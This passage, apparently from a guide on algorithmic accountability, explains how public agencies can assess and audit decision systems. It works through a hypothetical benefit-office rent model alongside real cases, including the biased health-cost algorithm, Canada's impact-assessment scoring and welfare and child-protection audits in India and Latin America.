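But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of conditions, because of barriers such as poorer access to care. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill they were, even though the developer had excluded race from the model. Cost was an understandable target, because the programme existed partly to save money and other developers had made the same choice.

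To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the enrolment line with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu present this as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but that is true only if the new measure removes the whole gap in health.

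Changing the target made a smaller difference in real models that the researchers trained. When the model predicted total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group. Their share was 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This version reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

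The rent model also has a proxy target, because it predicts whether paperwork is complete, while the office wants to know who is entitled to help. The fairness test can detect the difference because caseworkers judge whether each claim is valid. If the office had defined a valid claim as one with every field filled in, the comparison would have excluded subtenants without a written lease, and the ranking might well have passed.

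### Should an audit question the objective?

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue more broadly from the health-care case that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen its objective. A statistically balanced system can still serve a punitive welfare policy. They call this risk "bias laundering". A political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, the system passes a test, and the institution can then present the choice to the public with the authority of an audit. They want every audit of a consequential system to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest the decision.

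An audit needs fixed criteria to be repeatable. If two auditors have different views of what a welfare office should be doing, they may reach opposite findings about the same system, and next year's audit will not show whether anything has improved. Vadlamani and colleagues hold that auditing requires a quantifiable specification and that trusted specifications are scarce outside fairness. They describe much work on AI safety as relying on people to know unsafe behaviour when they see it. Auditors who judged objectives without agreed criteria would likewise have to rely on knowing a bad objective when they saw one.

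The health-care case partly supports both sides. An audit that checked only the cost forecasts would have passed the system, as Ragnedda and Ruiu fear. But the researchers exposed the bias with a fixed measurement, the number of chronic conditions at each score, which the manufacturer could repeat on its own patients. Auditors can therefore treat part of the question about objectives as an ordinary criterion by measuring how closely the proxy follows what it stands for in each group.

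Auditors can also use documents to check some of Ragnedda and Ruiu's other points, such as whether the office recorded the alternatives it considered and whether its contract guarantees access to change logs and incident reports. It is much harder to see how auditors could consistently judge whether an objective is legitimate. Ragnedda and Ruiu make their case in an opinion article and report no trial of the idea.

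### Who should choose the criteria

A named official at the benefit office should choose the criteria, because the office made the promise and takes the decisions. The software company would be tempted to pick a measure that its product already meets. An auditor who chose the measure after seeing the data could pick one that gives the verdict they want. The official should consult applicants before choosing. Ragnedda and Ruiu would go further and give affected communities standing to influence the objectives before deployment.

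The official should sign and date the criteria, so that anyone can check that they were set before the results were known. The office should also publish the results for the measures it decided against. This takes almost no extra work, since all four of Amsterdam's measures are calculated from the same counts of right and wrong flags. If the office later changes a criterion, its next report should give the result under both the old and new versions.

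A written specification can define what counts as a failure and who must respond, and it lets another auditor repeat the work. But it can't protect a group that nobody thought to include. Amsterdam's reweighting addressed bias by nationality but not other biases, such as the one against full-time parents. An office that relies on its supplier's paperwork may also miss whatever the supplier missed. Puhlfürß and colleagues read ten model cards and found that developers consistently described their data and test results but tended to overlook explainability, user autonomy and fairness.

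A specification also cannot resolve a disagreement about whether to use the system at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables from Smart Check, including age. But in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The project's manager told the journalists that he doubted the council would ever have supported the idea. Spreading wrongful investigations evenly would not have met the council's objection, because a burden can be shared equally and still be unnecessary. Elected politicians are better placed than an auditor to decide whether to use such a system, and they should decide before anyone at the office starts choosing thresholds.

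## Carrying out an impact assessment on a system in use

Suppose the city council has approved the rent model and the benefit office has used it for a year. An impact assessment can now draw on evidence that nobody had before launch. Staff can read closed cases, complaints and the reasons caseworkers gave for overruling the ranking, and ask subtenants how they got through the six weeks. But they will also be under more pressure to find nothing wrong, because the office has paid for the model and reorganised its work around it.

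### Listing the systems

The assessors first need a list of every system that makes decisions about applicants or helps staff make them. At the benefit office this might include the rent model, a program that reads scanned documents, a chatbot on the website, and a spreadsheet formula that a caseworker wrote to choose whom to phone first. Nobody bought the formula, so no contract mentions it, and its author may not think of it as a system. The assessors will probably miss it if they ask managers to report their AI tools. They are more likely to find it if they ask each team how it decides which case to handle next.

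New York City still has no complete list of the AI tools its agencies use. In 2023 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, criticised the agencies' "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports on his follow-up, which found that the city had only partly carried out his recommendations by April 2026. The city relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some of its risk assessments were voluntary. A spokesperson pointed out that the city's annual report in March had documented a record number of tools, but that report could still omit tools the agencies hadn't disclosed.

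Canada's federal government published its first AI register in November 2025. It compiled the register from records it already had, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and requests for access to information, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. This method relies less on departments volunteering information, but it will miss any system those records don't mention. The government calls the register an early version and has asked for feedback.

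The information a register records about each system matters, as well as the number of systems it lists. Das and Ahmed (2026), who analysed all 409 systems in the Canadian register, argue that such registers shape what the public can hold a government accountable for, and so do not neutrally reflect what it does. If the benefit office's list had a column for the supplier and none for what happens to people with low scores, readers would learn who sold the rent model but not about the six-week wait.

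Reviewers disagree about the AI inventory that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office found that it contained the required information, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) adds that the records give little detail about how well the immigration enforcement tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have failed to meet even the minimal standards the Trump administration set. The disagreement may be partly over whether an agency satisfies a rule by putting something in every field.

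### Deciding which systems need an assessment

The office can't examine every system in the same depth, so it makes sense to ask first whether a mistake, or a pattern of mistakes, could make someone lose money, a home, their liberty or a legal right, or wait longer to get it. The rent model clearly meets this test. The document reader probably does too, since a misread scan could send a valid claim down the slow route.

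The law may also require an assessment. The table compares three such duties, one each from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's AI Act and M-25-21, a White House memorandum to federal agencies. The EU has postponed the AI Act duty to December 2027.

| Rule | What triggers an assessment | Who carries it out | Is an update compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | A use of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | Yes, where necessary: the organisation must review its use of the data at least when the risk changes |
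| AI Act, Article 27 | First use of certain high-risk systems by a public body or a private provider of public services, or by any firm for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | The deployer | Yes, when the deployer considers that part of the assessment is out of date |
| M-25-21 | Use of AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety | The federal agency | Yes: the agency must plan when and how it will reassess |

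A European benefit office would probably fall under both EU rules, and the AI Act lets it build on the GDPR assessment. M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, so it would not cover an American city office.

All three rules let the organisation that wants to use the system judge first whether an assessment is due, and it may have reasons to decide that none is. In the opinion piece *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, says that DHS avoids classifying tools as high-risk by arguing that a human reviews their output. She calls this argument a fallacy. The benefit office could argue the same, since only a caseworker can refuse a claim. But the ranking has already put the claim in the six-week queue by the time a caseworker opens it, so the harm doesn't depend on what the caseworker decides.

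This argument would fail under Canada's federal rules, which cover any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes cases in which an officer makes the final decision. That seems the better test for the benefit office too.

An organisation can also accept that a rule applies and then exempt itself. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that a new provision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, even a ban on a particular use. If the benefit office allows waivers, it should at least publish each one with the reason and an end date.

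### Describing the real use

The assessors need to find out what staff do with the rent model's scores, because the supplier's manual will describe only the intended use, which is to sort applications by how complete they are. They might sit with caseworkers for a few days and learn that a manager has started using low scores to decide whom to visit at home. They can also ask each team what it would do differently without the scores. If the home-visit team says it would have to choose its visits another way, the scores have a second use that nobody approved.

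The description should also cover what happens before and after the score. A charity may help applicants with the form, which would raise their scores, and a caseworker who sees a low score may read the file more suspiciously. The assessors can then trace whom each part of the process might hurt, and how.

This usually identifies groups that a standard list of age, sex and ethnicity would miss, such as subtenants, people who gave up when the office asked for bank statements, and people who never applied. The last group includes a subtenant's flatmates, who may lose their home if the rent goes unpaid but don't appear in the office's data.

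### Consulting the people affected

Consultation works better after the assessors have described the real use, because people can't comment on a use they don't know about. In San José, California, a pilot project trained computer vision software to detect potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, from Data & Society, reports that the city's privacy office was already working with Data & Society on a way for community organisations to respond to the pilot and influence its scope. Residents asked only about potholes would have had little reason to object, but the public reacted fiercely when a journalist reported on the tents and vehicles.

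At the benefit office, the assessors should show the tenants' association the real process, including the home visits, while the office can still change it. They should pay people for their time and interview some applicants without their caseworkers present, since applicants may fear that criticism will affect their claims. Afterwards the office should tell everyone it consulted which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

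### Rating harms and giving each one an owner

On many risk forms, assessors multiply severity by likelihood. If each is rated from one to five, a very unlikely eviction scores five (5 × 1), and so does a confusing letter that almost everyone receives but that does little damage (1 × 5). An office with limited money might fix the letter first because it is cheaper. It is safer to record separately how severe and how likely each harm is, how many people it would affect and whether anyone can undo it, and to deal with severe and irreversible harms first.

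Each harm then needs a countermeasure and a person with the authority to carry it out. The entries below are invented.

| Harm | Who bears it | Can the office undo it? | Countermeasure | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks without rent money | Subtenants without a written lease | It can pay the arrears but cannot reverse an eviction | Accept a landlord's letter in place of a lease, and pay an advance to anyone at risk of eviction | Head of the benefit office |
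| A home visit prompted by a low score | Applicants with incomplete paperwork | No | Forbid this use and hide the scores from the visiting team | Head of home visits |
| Giving up when the office asks for bank statements | People who struggle with forms | Partly, by reopening claims | Phone applicants before closing a claim | Head of casework |

The owner also needs a deadline and a budget. Some countermeasures depend on the supplier. For example, if the model can't recognise a landlord's letter as proof of a tenancy, accepting such a letter will not raise the applicant's score, and the head of the office will have to send these claims to the fast track by hand until the supplier changes the model.

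### Publishing the assessment and deciding when to repeat it

The published version should describe how the system is really used, the harms, including any the office has decided to accept, and the owners and their deadlines. The GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish their assessments, and few do. An office may have good reason to hold back details that would help people cheat, such as the exact effect of each form field on the score, but that seldom justifies withholding the whole document.

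People also need a way to respond. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) sets out an early template for public agencies, with a period for public comment, another for formal challenges, and renewal of the assessment.

The office should write down in advance what will trigger a repeat:

- **A new version**, such as an update that changes how the model scores an empty lease field.
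- **A new purpose**, such as the home visits.
- **A new population**, such as the first-time claimants who apply after a factory closes.
- **An incident**, such as an eviction during the six-week wait.
- **A date**, perhaps once a year, in case nobody notices the other four.

Assessors don't always have to repeat the whole assessment when something changes. After a software update, they might check only the harms it could affect, but if the system is given a new purpose, they would have to return to the description of its real use. The office can't respond to updates it doesn't know about, so its contract should require the supplier to announce every new version and let the office test it. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments that license proprietary software to keep the government's right to access and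 test all released versions for audits and investigations.

### A worked score from Canada

Canada's federal government turns much of this work into a questionnaire that produces a score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a web page dated 28 May 2026, sets out the current rules. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to manage the risks. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the final result. After that, they must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

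Suppose the benefit office were a federal department. The table shows the highest possible score in each risk area and an invented score for the rent model.

| Risk area | Maximum | Rent model |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automation, people served) | 22 | 12 |
| System (capabilities, who built it) | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm (whether anyone can explain it, whether it keeps learning) | 15 | 8 |
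| Decision (what kind of decision it supports) | 8 | 8 |
| Impact (effects on rights, health, income and so on) | 52 | 28 |
| Data (personal information, quality, bias) | 55 | 26 |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** | **91** |

The raw score of 91 is 53.8% of the maximum. Scores up to 25% put a system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III and anything higher at Level IV. The rent model would therefore be at Level III, "high impact".

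The mitigation answers are worth up to 77 points, and a department that earns at least 80% of them gets a 15% reduction in its raw score. The benefit office would need 62 points, which would lower its score from 91 to 77.35, or 45.8% of the maximum, and move the rent model from Level III to Level II. With 61 points, it would get no reduction. The reduction changes the level only for systems near the bottom of a band, which for Level III means raw scores of up to about 59% of the maximum.

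This one point would greatly change what the benefit office has to do. Under the 2023 directive, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while a system at Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement. At Level III, a caseworker would have to approve each of the 600 fast payments a month. The department's most senior official would also have to approve the system before launch, and staff would have to take training courses. At Level II, the office could let the ranking trigger the payments and would need neither the senior official's approval nor the courses. At either level, at least one outside expert would have to review the system.

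The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025, so departments should check these duties against the current appendix. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, kept the rule on human decisions at Levels III and IV. It would also have required a senior official's approval at Levels I and II, and required departments to record complaints and when staff overrule a system.

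### What self-scoring can miss

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of several assessment forms, describes how the department that wants the system answers the questions while the website calculates the score in real time. A manager at the benefit office can therefore see that the office is one mitigation point short of the reduction, without which it would have to find staff for 600 more decisions a month. The manager might add a real safeguard, which the reduction should encourage, or interpret one of the 41 questions more generously.

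Honest answers can also produce a misleading score. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on a risk question, the lowest score makes the system appear safer when, for example, the benefit office has never looked into how the ranking affects subtenants.

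A department might disagree with how the assessment weights its questions. Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could score nothing for it and still earn 87% of the total, enough for the reduction. The highest possible scores for the impact on people and the type of decision add up to 60 points, or 36% of the risk total. A system with no other risk points would be at Level II no matter how badly it could hurt someone. The level therefore does not measure harm alone, although few real systems would score zero for data and everything else.

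The main safeguard is expert review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to first check the department's answers against the available evidence and, if they find discrepancies, to pause until the department has dealt with them. This should catch many generous answers. But the department selects the reviewers and may pay them, which the guide lists as a possible conflict of interest. Reviewers also don't have to reproduce the system's results.

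Review is also compulsory only from Level II upwards, so a department that underestimates its risks and lands at Level I avoids the check that could expose the mistake. One Level I system helps to prioritise work on employment insurance claims. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for it, from an older version of the questionnaire, give a raw score of 30, with no duty to obtain a review or notify claimants. Level I may well be right, because officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, but no outside expert had to confirm the rating.

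Publishing the answers provides another check, because a researcher or a claimant can question them. The questionnaire may also improve, since the government team that oversees it calls it a work in progress (World Privacy Forum, 2024).

A questionnaire like Canada's is still useful. It makes departments answer the same questions, ties the answers to specific duties and leaves a public record. The benefit office could use it as a checklist and have someone outside the project check the answers, whatever the system's impact level.

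### What gets in the way inside an organisation

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually detailed account of how a large audio-streaming platform, which introduced central rules for its algorithms in 2021, assessed many of its own systems. Trained representatives helped product teams fill in a form of more than two dozen questions. The researchers analysed 107 completed assessments and interviewed eight employees, including engineers, product leaders and some of the representatives.

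The form's questions included whether a team had measured unequal outcomes for listeners or creators and what the realistic worst case would be. The teams found that one model generated compilations of an artist's work only if the artist had released a minimum number of tracks, which excluded people with small catalogues. They also found that fraud detection systems could cancel genuine subscriptions, and that recommendations could be less relevant in countries where the company had little data. A general checklist would probably not have mentioned small catalogues, so it is useful to ask the people who know the product.

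Ashar and colleagues sort the obstacles into three groups:

- **Technical problems and methods.** Teams didn't know how to evaluate fairness, what baseline to compare results with, or how large a problem had to be before they should act.
- **Infrastructure and operations.** Some teams had inherited old systems that nobody fully understood. Others lacked data for the tests, or depended on another team's system and could not get that team to fix it.
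- **Resources and priorities.** Teams lacked time and engineers, and work they had identified in an assessment had to compete with other product plans.

The benefit office would face similar difficulties. It depends on its supplier much as a streaming team depends on the team whose data it uses, but with less influence. Managers also judge its caseworkers by the number of claims they close, so an hour spent re-examining an old claim counts against the caseworker. A contract that obliges the supplier to cooperate and a few hours of protected staff time each month might solve these problems, but a better form won't.

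Ashar and colleagues credit the assessments with benefits including formal projects that improved recommendations and search, better data for tracking the platform's effects, and less collection of unnecessary data. They also acknowledge that assessments don't always create momentum or solutions. They did not compare assessed systems with similar unassessed ones, so some of the improvements might have happened anyway. The platform's assessments also relied on what employees thought might go wrong. The researchers suggest that future work engage directly with people who may have been harmed.

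The employees asked for examples of teams that had done the work well, step-by-step guides, automated alerts, and experts who could join or advise a team. They also wanted leaders to put the fixes on product schedules, which may matter most because a team that knows what is wrong still needs permission to spend time fixing it.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

A more basic criticism is that the people who carry out an assessment help to create the "impacts" they measure. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) accept that the harms are real, but argue that an impact is a category assessors construct so that an organisation can measure a harm and someone can answer for it. The category assessors choose can leave out much of what people suffer.

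Suppose that before the benefit office bought the model, every applicant waited four weeks. With the ranking, 600 applicants wait a week and 400 wait six weeks, an average of three weeks. If the assessors define the impact as the average wait, they will report an improvement of a week, but if they define it as the number of people who wait more than a month, they will report a rise from none to 400. Both figures are correct, but neither includes evictions, which the office can only learn about by asking.

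More careful measurement won't remove the problem, because somebody has to choose what to measure. The office will favour impacts that it already records and can improve. Over time its staff may treat a good figure as proof that applicants are doing well, and the assessment won't cover other problems that subtenants complain about.

The proposed answer is to give someone other than the assessors a say. In theories of accountability, a forum is a body that an organisation must explain itself to. It can ask questions, judge the answers and impose consequences. A Data & Society report breaks impact assessment into ten components, including the relationship between the organisation and its forum, and examines how each can fail. The benefit office's forum could be a city council committee that includes tenants. It could reject the average wait as a measure, order a survey of evictions, or suspend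 the ranking until the office had a remedy for subtenants.

Existing bodies often have only some of these powers. New York's comptroller can question city agencies and publish a critical judgement, but three years after he did so, the city had only partly carried out his recommendations. The city must now create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate the risks of agencies' tools and set up a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026, and Route Fifty reports that the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work. Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise the city on Smart Check but could not stop the pilot.

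Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, has more power. Under the 2023 directive, a Level IV system may not operate without the Board's approval. The Board is outside the department that wants the system, but it is part of the same government and doesn't represent the people the system affects. At Level III, the head of the department gives the approval.

The case for a forum with real power is persuasive, but it rests mainly on reasoning and on experience with other kinds of impact assessment. Ashar and colleagues describe a surprising lack of research into how well algorithmic assessments work at scale, so there is little evidence on whether a forum would improve them. A forum would also need expert advice and access to the supplier's records. Without them, the office could satisfy it with a confident presentation. The forum would have to listen to more than the office's critics,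 because suspending the ranking would help some subtenants but make many of the 600 people on the fast track wait longer for their rent money.

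## Auditing a live system

Once the impact assessment has shown who the ranking might disadvantage, auditors can measure whether it does. They need to decide on the procedure before they open any files, so that someone else can repeat their work.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google employees, sets out an early template for auditors inside a company. It has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates them with an imaginary consultancy that has one client who wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and another who wants a tool to screen for child abuse. By the end of the audit, the consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and cancel the child abuse tool.

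Raji and colleagues designed the procedure for use before launch, when cancelling a product affects no users. The rent model already has a thousand applicants a month, some of whom may have lost money because of it. The table shows how each step changes.

| Step | Before launch, following Raji and colleagues | Once the system is running |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Review the intended use and the harms it could cause | Name the version, the dates and the decisions to examine, including uses that staff have added |
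| Access | Identify the teams involved and interview the engineers | Agree in writing which records the office and the supplier will hand over, and who may publish the results |
| Evidence | Collect design documents and descriptions of the model and its data | Also collect scores, decisions, overrides, complaints and outcomes |
| Testing | Feed the model inputs designed to make it fail | Also compare real decisions with the criteria |
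| Findings | Update the risk analysis and recommend design changes | Also estimate how many people the fault has already affected |
| Reply | Auditors and engineers draw up a plan to reduce the risks | The office and the supplier answer each finding in writing |

### From the scope to the reply

The rent model's auditors might assess only one version of the model, over the six months from March to August, against the office's criteria for fairness and contestability. They should also list what they leave out, such as the chatbot on the office's website. Otherwise the city may later present the audit as covering everything.

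Auditors should first ask that nobody delete anything. If the office's software erases its logs after 90 days, half the evidence for a six-month audit will be gone before the auditors have finished negotiating access. They also need to run invented applications on a copy of the system, because invented applications on the real one would take places in the queue from real applicants.

A finding should state the criterion, the evidence, the size of the problem and how certain the auditors are. In the earlier example, the sample contained 720 valid claims, and the ranking sent 47% of the subtenants' valid claims to the slow route, compared with 20% of the leaseholders'. Allowing for chance, the true gap is probably between 20 and 34 percentage points, so even the lowest likely figure is far above the office's limit of five.

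Both the office and the software company should see the draft and have a few weeks to correct factual errors, but neither should be able to remove a finding. If the company replies that the caseworkers were too generous in judging subtenants' claims, the auditors can cite how often two caseworkers agreed on the same claim. Readers can judge the argument themselves if the final report prints each reply beside the finding it disputes.

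### Four ways to test the system

The auditors can choose among four designs, which need different access and answer different questions.

| Design | What auditors need | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of recorded decisions | Scores, decisions and outcomes for real applicants | How each group fared, and how large the gap was | What caused the gap |
| Matched test cases | A way to submit invented applications and see the scores | That changing one detail changes the score | How many real applicants this affects, and what caseworkers then do |
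| White-box examination | The model, its code and its training data | Which inputs the model uses, and whose data it learned from | What happens to applicants |
| Observation of staff | Permission to watch caseworkers and interview them | How people use the scores in practice | How common each habit is, unless the auditors watch many people |

Recorded decisions are the best evidence of what happened to real people. But subtenants may differ from leaseholders in several ways. If they also send fewer bank statements, the records alone may not show whether the missing lease or the missing statements put them on the slow route.

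Matched cases can show whether a missing lease lowers an application's score. The auditors could copy 200 applications and replace the lease in each copy with a landlord's letter, changing nothing else. If the score drops in nearly every pair, the missing lease is lowering it. The result applies only to the applications they copied, so these should resemble the ones the office receives.

White-box examination can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. If the training data contains no subtenants, for example, the auditors know that the model's scores for subtenants are guesswork. But having the code for a complex model doesn't mean anyone can explain a particular score.

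Auditors can watch staff to see how they use the risk score. Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that audits of fraud detection should cover how examiners use a tool as well as whether its model is accurate, because people under pressure predictably rely too much on a risk score or look for familiar patterns. But caseworkers may be more careful while an auditor is sitting beside them. A stronger test would hide the score on a random selection of slow-route claims and compare those decisions with ones made with the score visible, much as the child-protection experiment did.

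Researchers disagree about how much access auditors need. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, agree with earlier researchers that black-box access is not enough for outside auditors, and point out that some outsiders get only documents. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the black box largely a myth because, in their experience, most evaluations need data on outcomes rather than access to a model's internals. They are probably right when the question is whether subtenants wait longer. But one of the most serious faults they report, in a child-welfare model described below, concerned which children the developers had left out of the training data, and outcomes alone would not have revealed it.

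### What is lost without records

Telangana, a state in southern India, uses a system called Samagra Vedika to decide who is eligible for welfare. It links records about the same person from different government databases, even when the name or address is spelled differently. Al Jazeera reported that a woman named Maher Bee was refused subsidised food because the algorithm had wrongly tagged her family as owning a car.

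Amnesty International (2024) spent a year trying to find out how often such things happened. The software belongs to a private company, Posidex, and public agencies refused requests for the code and data, saying the company had rights over them. Indian law allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs a company's, but according to Amnesty, the authority did not weigh the two interests.

Amnesty's researchers then planned to test EntityMatch, the general product on which the state's system is based, but abandoned the plan because of the software's price. They would have sent it many sets of invented records, varying how many belonged to the same person. Knowing the right answers, they could have measured how often the software found real duplicates, how often it linked records of different people, and whether it made more mistakes about some groups than others.

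Even a completed test of EntityMatch would not have shown whether Telangana's system was sound or how many families it had wrongly excluded, because Amnesty did not know the state's matching threshold. Software of this kind scores how alike two records are, and whoever runs it chooses how high the score must be to count as a match. A low threshold links more strangers, while a high one misses more duplicates.

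Maher Bee's case shows that at least one serious error occurred. Without records, outsiders can't tell whether such errors affect one family in ten or one in ten thousand, or whether this one came from the vehicle register or the matching. A senior official defended the state's system to Al Jazeera, saying that the old in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, while the new system was transparent and accountable. An auditor would also need records to test that claim, from both before and after the change.

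Through requests under India's right-to-information law, Amnesty learned how the state's data was structured, though it did not get the data itself. The researchers used this information to design their invented records. Amnesty also observes that almost all successful audits by outsiders have involved technology that the public agency built or owned. This is another reason for the benefit office to put auditors' access in its contract.

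### Two audits that had the records

Robot Laura, the Brazilian system that warns hospitals about deteriorating patients, had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits by 2021. It uses each patient's last five sets of vital signs, and each hospital's medical team negotiates when the system should raise an alert. Eticas audited it for the Inter-American Development Bank. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the auditors interviewed developers and clinical staff, reviewed the handling of personal data, and analysed 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil.

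The model predicts death in hospital and deliberately overpredicts it as a precaution. It predicted that 31.2% of men and 26.2% of women would die, but 17.4% and 12.3% did. This kept false negatives to between 5% and 6%. The model performed worse for younger women, which the overall figures did not show. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of its alerts for men were correct, compared with 39.3% for women. Women in this age group also had a false negative rate 1.43 times that of the comparison group, above the auditors' limit of 1.25. The auditors recommended warning staff about this group, recalibrating the model around its cut-off, and publishing error rates by group.

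These figures come from one of about 40 hospitals and clinics, and others may have set different thresholds. As in many audits of live systems, the results are also hard to interpret because an alert can change the outcome. If a nurse responds in time and the patient survives, the alert will look like a false alarm in the data. To separate false alarms from lives saved, an auditor also has to know what staff did after each alert.

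Eticas's audit of a national child-welfare model in Latin America was more alarming. The model scores 3.9 million children every month, using 280 variables from seven official sources, and generates a suggested alert for the 5% with the highest scores. Local childhood offices in pilot areas use the lists to decide which children to help first. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but it remains unpublished. Galdon Clavell and Magaard described the findings in 2026 without naming the country.

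The system predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family, although its users are told that it measures the child's vulnerability. The developers tried five proxy targets and picked this one because it was the easiest to predict. A child in great danger may still get a low score if the agency has never noticed them.

The auditors also found that the developers had excluded 16- and 17-year-olds and children with no information about their parents from both training and testing, although the model still scores both groups. The model uses 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. The developers had deliberately left out indigenous status, but indigenous children still received higher risk predictions than other children, and leaving it out had mainly made this difference harder to monitor.

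Some of these gaps may reflect real differences in risk, which the ratios alone can't rule out. The mismatch between the stated purpose and the target is harder to excuse, as is scoring children unlike any in the training data. Because the report stayed secret, outsiders can't tell whether the ministry fixed either problem. Eticas assumes the system is still running.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

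The child-welfare model's developers reported a ranking score of 0.94, meaning a 94% chance that a random child who was later separated from their family scored higher than a random child who was not. The score does not mean that 94% of alerts are correct. At the threshold that triggers an alert, the model flagged 73% of the children who were later separated.

Even the 73% doesn't tell a caseworker how far to trust an alert. That depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the software company offers the benefit office an extra tool that flags suspected fraud, and advertises two figures:

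- **Sensitivity of 90%**: the tool flags 90% of fraudulent applications.
- **Specificity of 90%**: the tool leaves 90% of honest applications alone.

If 1% of the office's 1,000 monthly applications are fraudulent, 10 are fraudulent and 990 are honest. The tool flags nine of the fraudulent applications and 10% of the honest ones, which is 99. Of the 108 flagged applications, only nine, about 8%, are fraudulent.

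With p again for the base rate, the general formula for PPV, the share of flags that are correct, is:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The same tool gives very different results as fraud becomes rarer.

| Share of applications that are fraudulent | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 0.3% | 2.6% |

A supplier that tests its tool on a file in which half the applications are fraudulent can honestly report that 90% of its flags were correct. An auditor should therefore ask how common fraud was in the test data and how common it is in real use.

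Family separation, which the child-welfare model predicts, is rarer still, affecting about three children in every 1,000. If the reported rates held for all 3.9 million children, about 11,700 would be separated from their families and the model would flag about 8,500 of them. But flagging the top 5% would produce 195,000 alerts, and only about 4% of those would be followed by a separation. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend telling caseworkers the detection rate instead of the 0.94. That would help, but caseworkers also need the 4% figure, because they can't tell from the other two how many alerts are false.

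A list on which 4% of children are later separated still contains nearly 15 times as many such cases as a random list of the same size. Whether the list is worth using depends on whether an alert leads to help for the family or to an investigation.

Rare events also make it hard to measure what a system misses. After the fraud tool flags its 108 applications, on average only one of the remaining 892 is fraudulent. An auditor who investigates 100 of these at random will probably find no fraud, and could wrongly conclude that the tool catches all of it. The auditor may have to combine many months of data, and comparing subtenants with leaseholders would take even longer.

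### An audit without technical tests

In November 2020, the drug company AstraZeneca published ethical principles for its use of data and AI. A year later, it hired outside auditors to check how far it had adopted them. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi followed the company for 12 months, sat in on the audit meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral research.

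The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance of AI, then looked more closely at selected projects. They relied on interviews and documents, and did not test any models, data or outputs. They asked open-ended questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair. One employee, puzzled by the focus on assumptions and paperwork, said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

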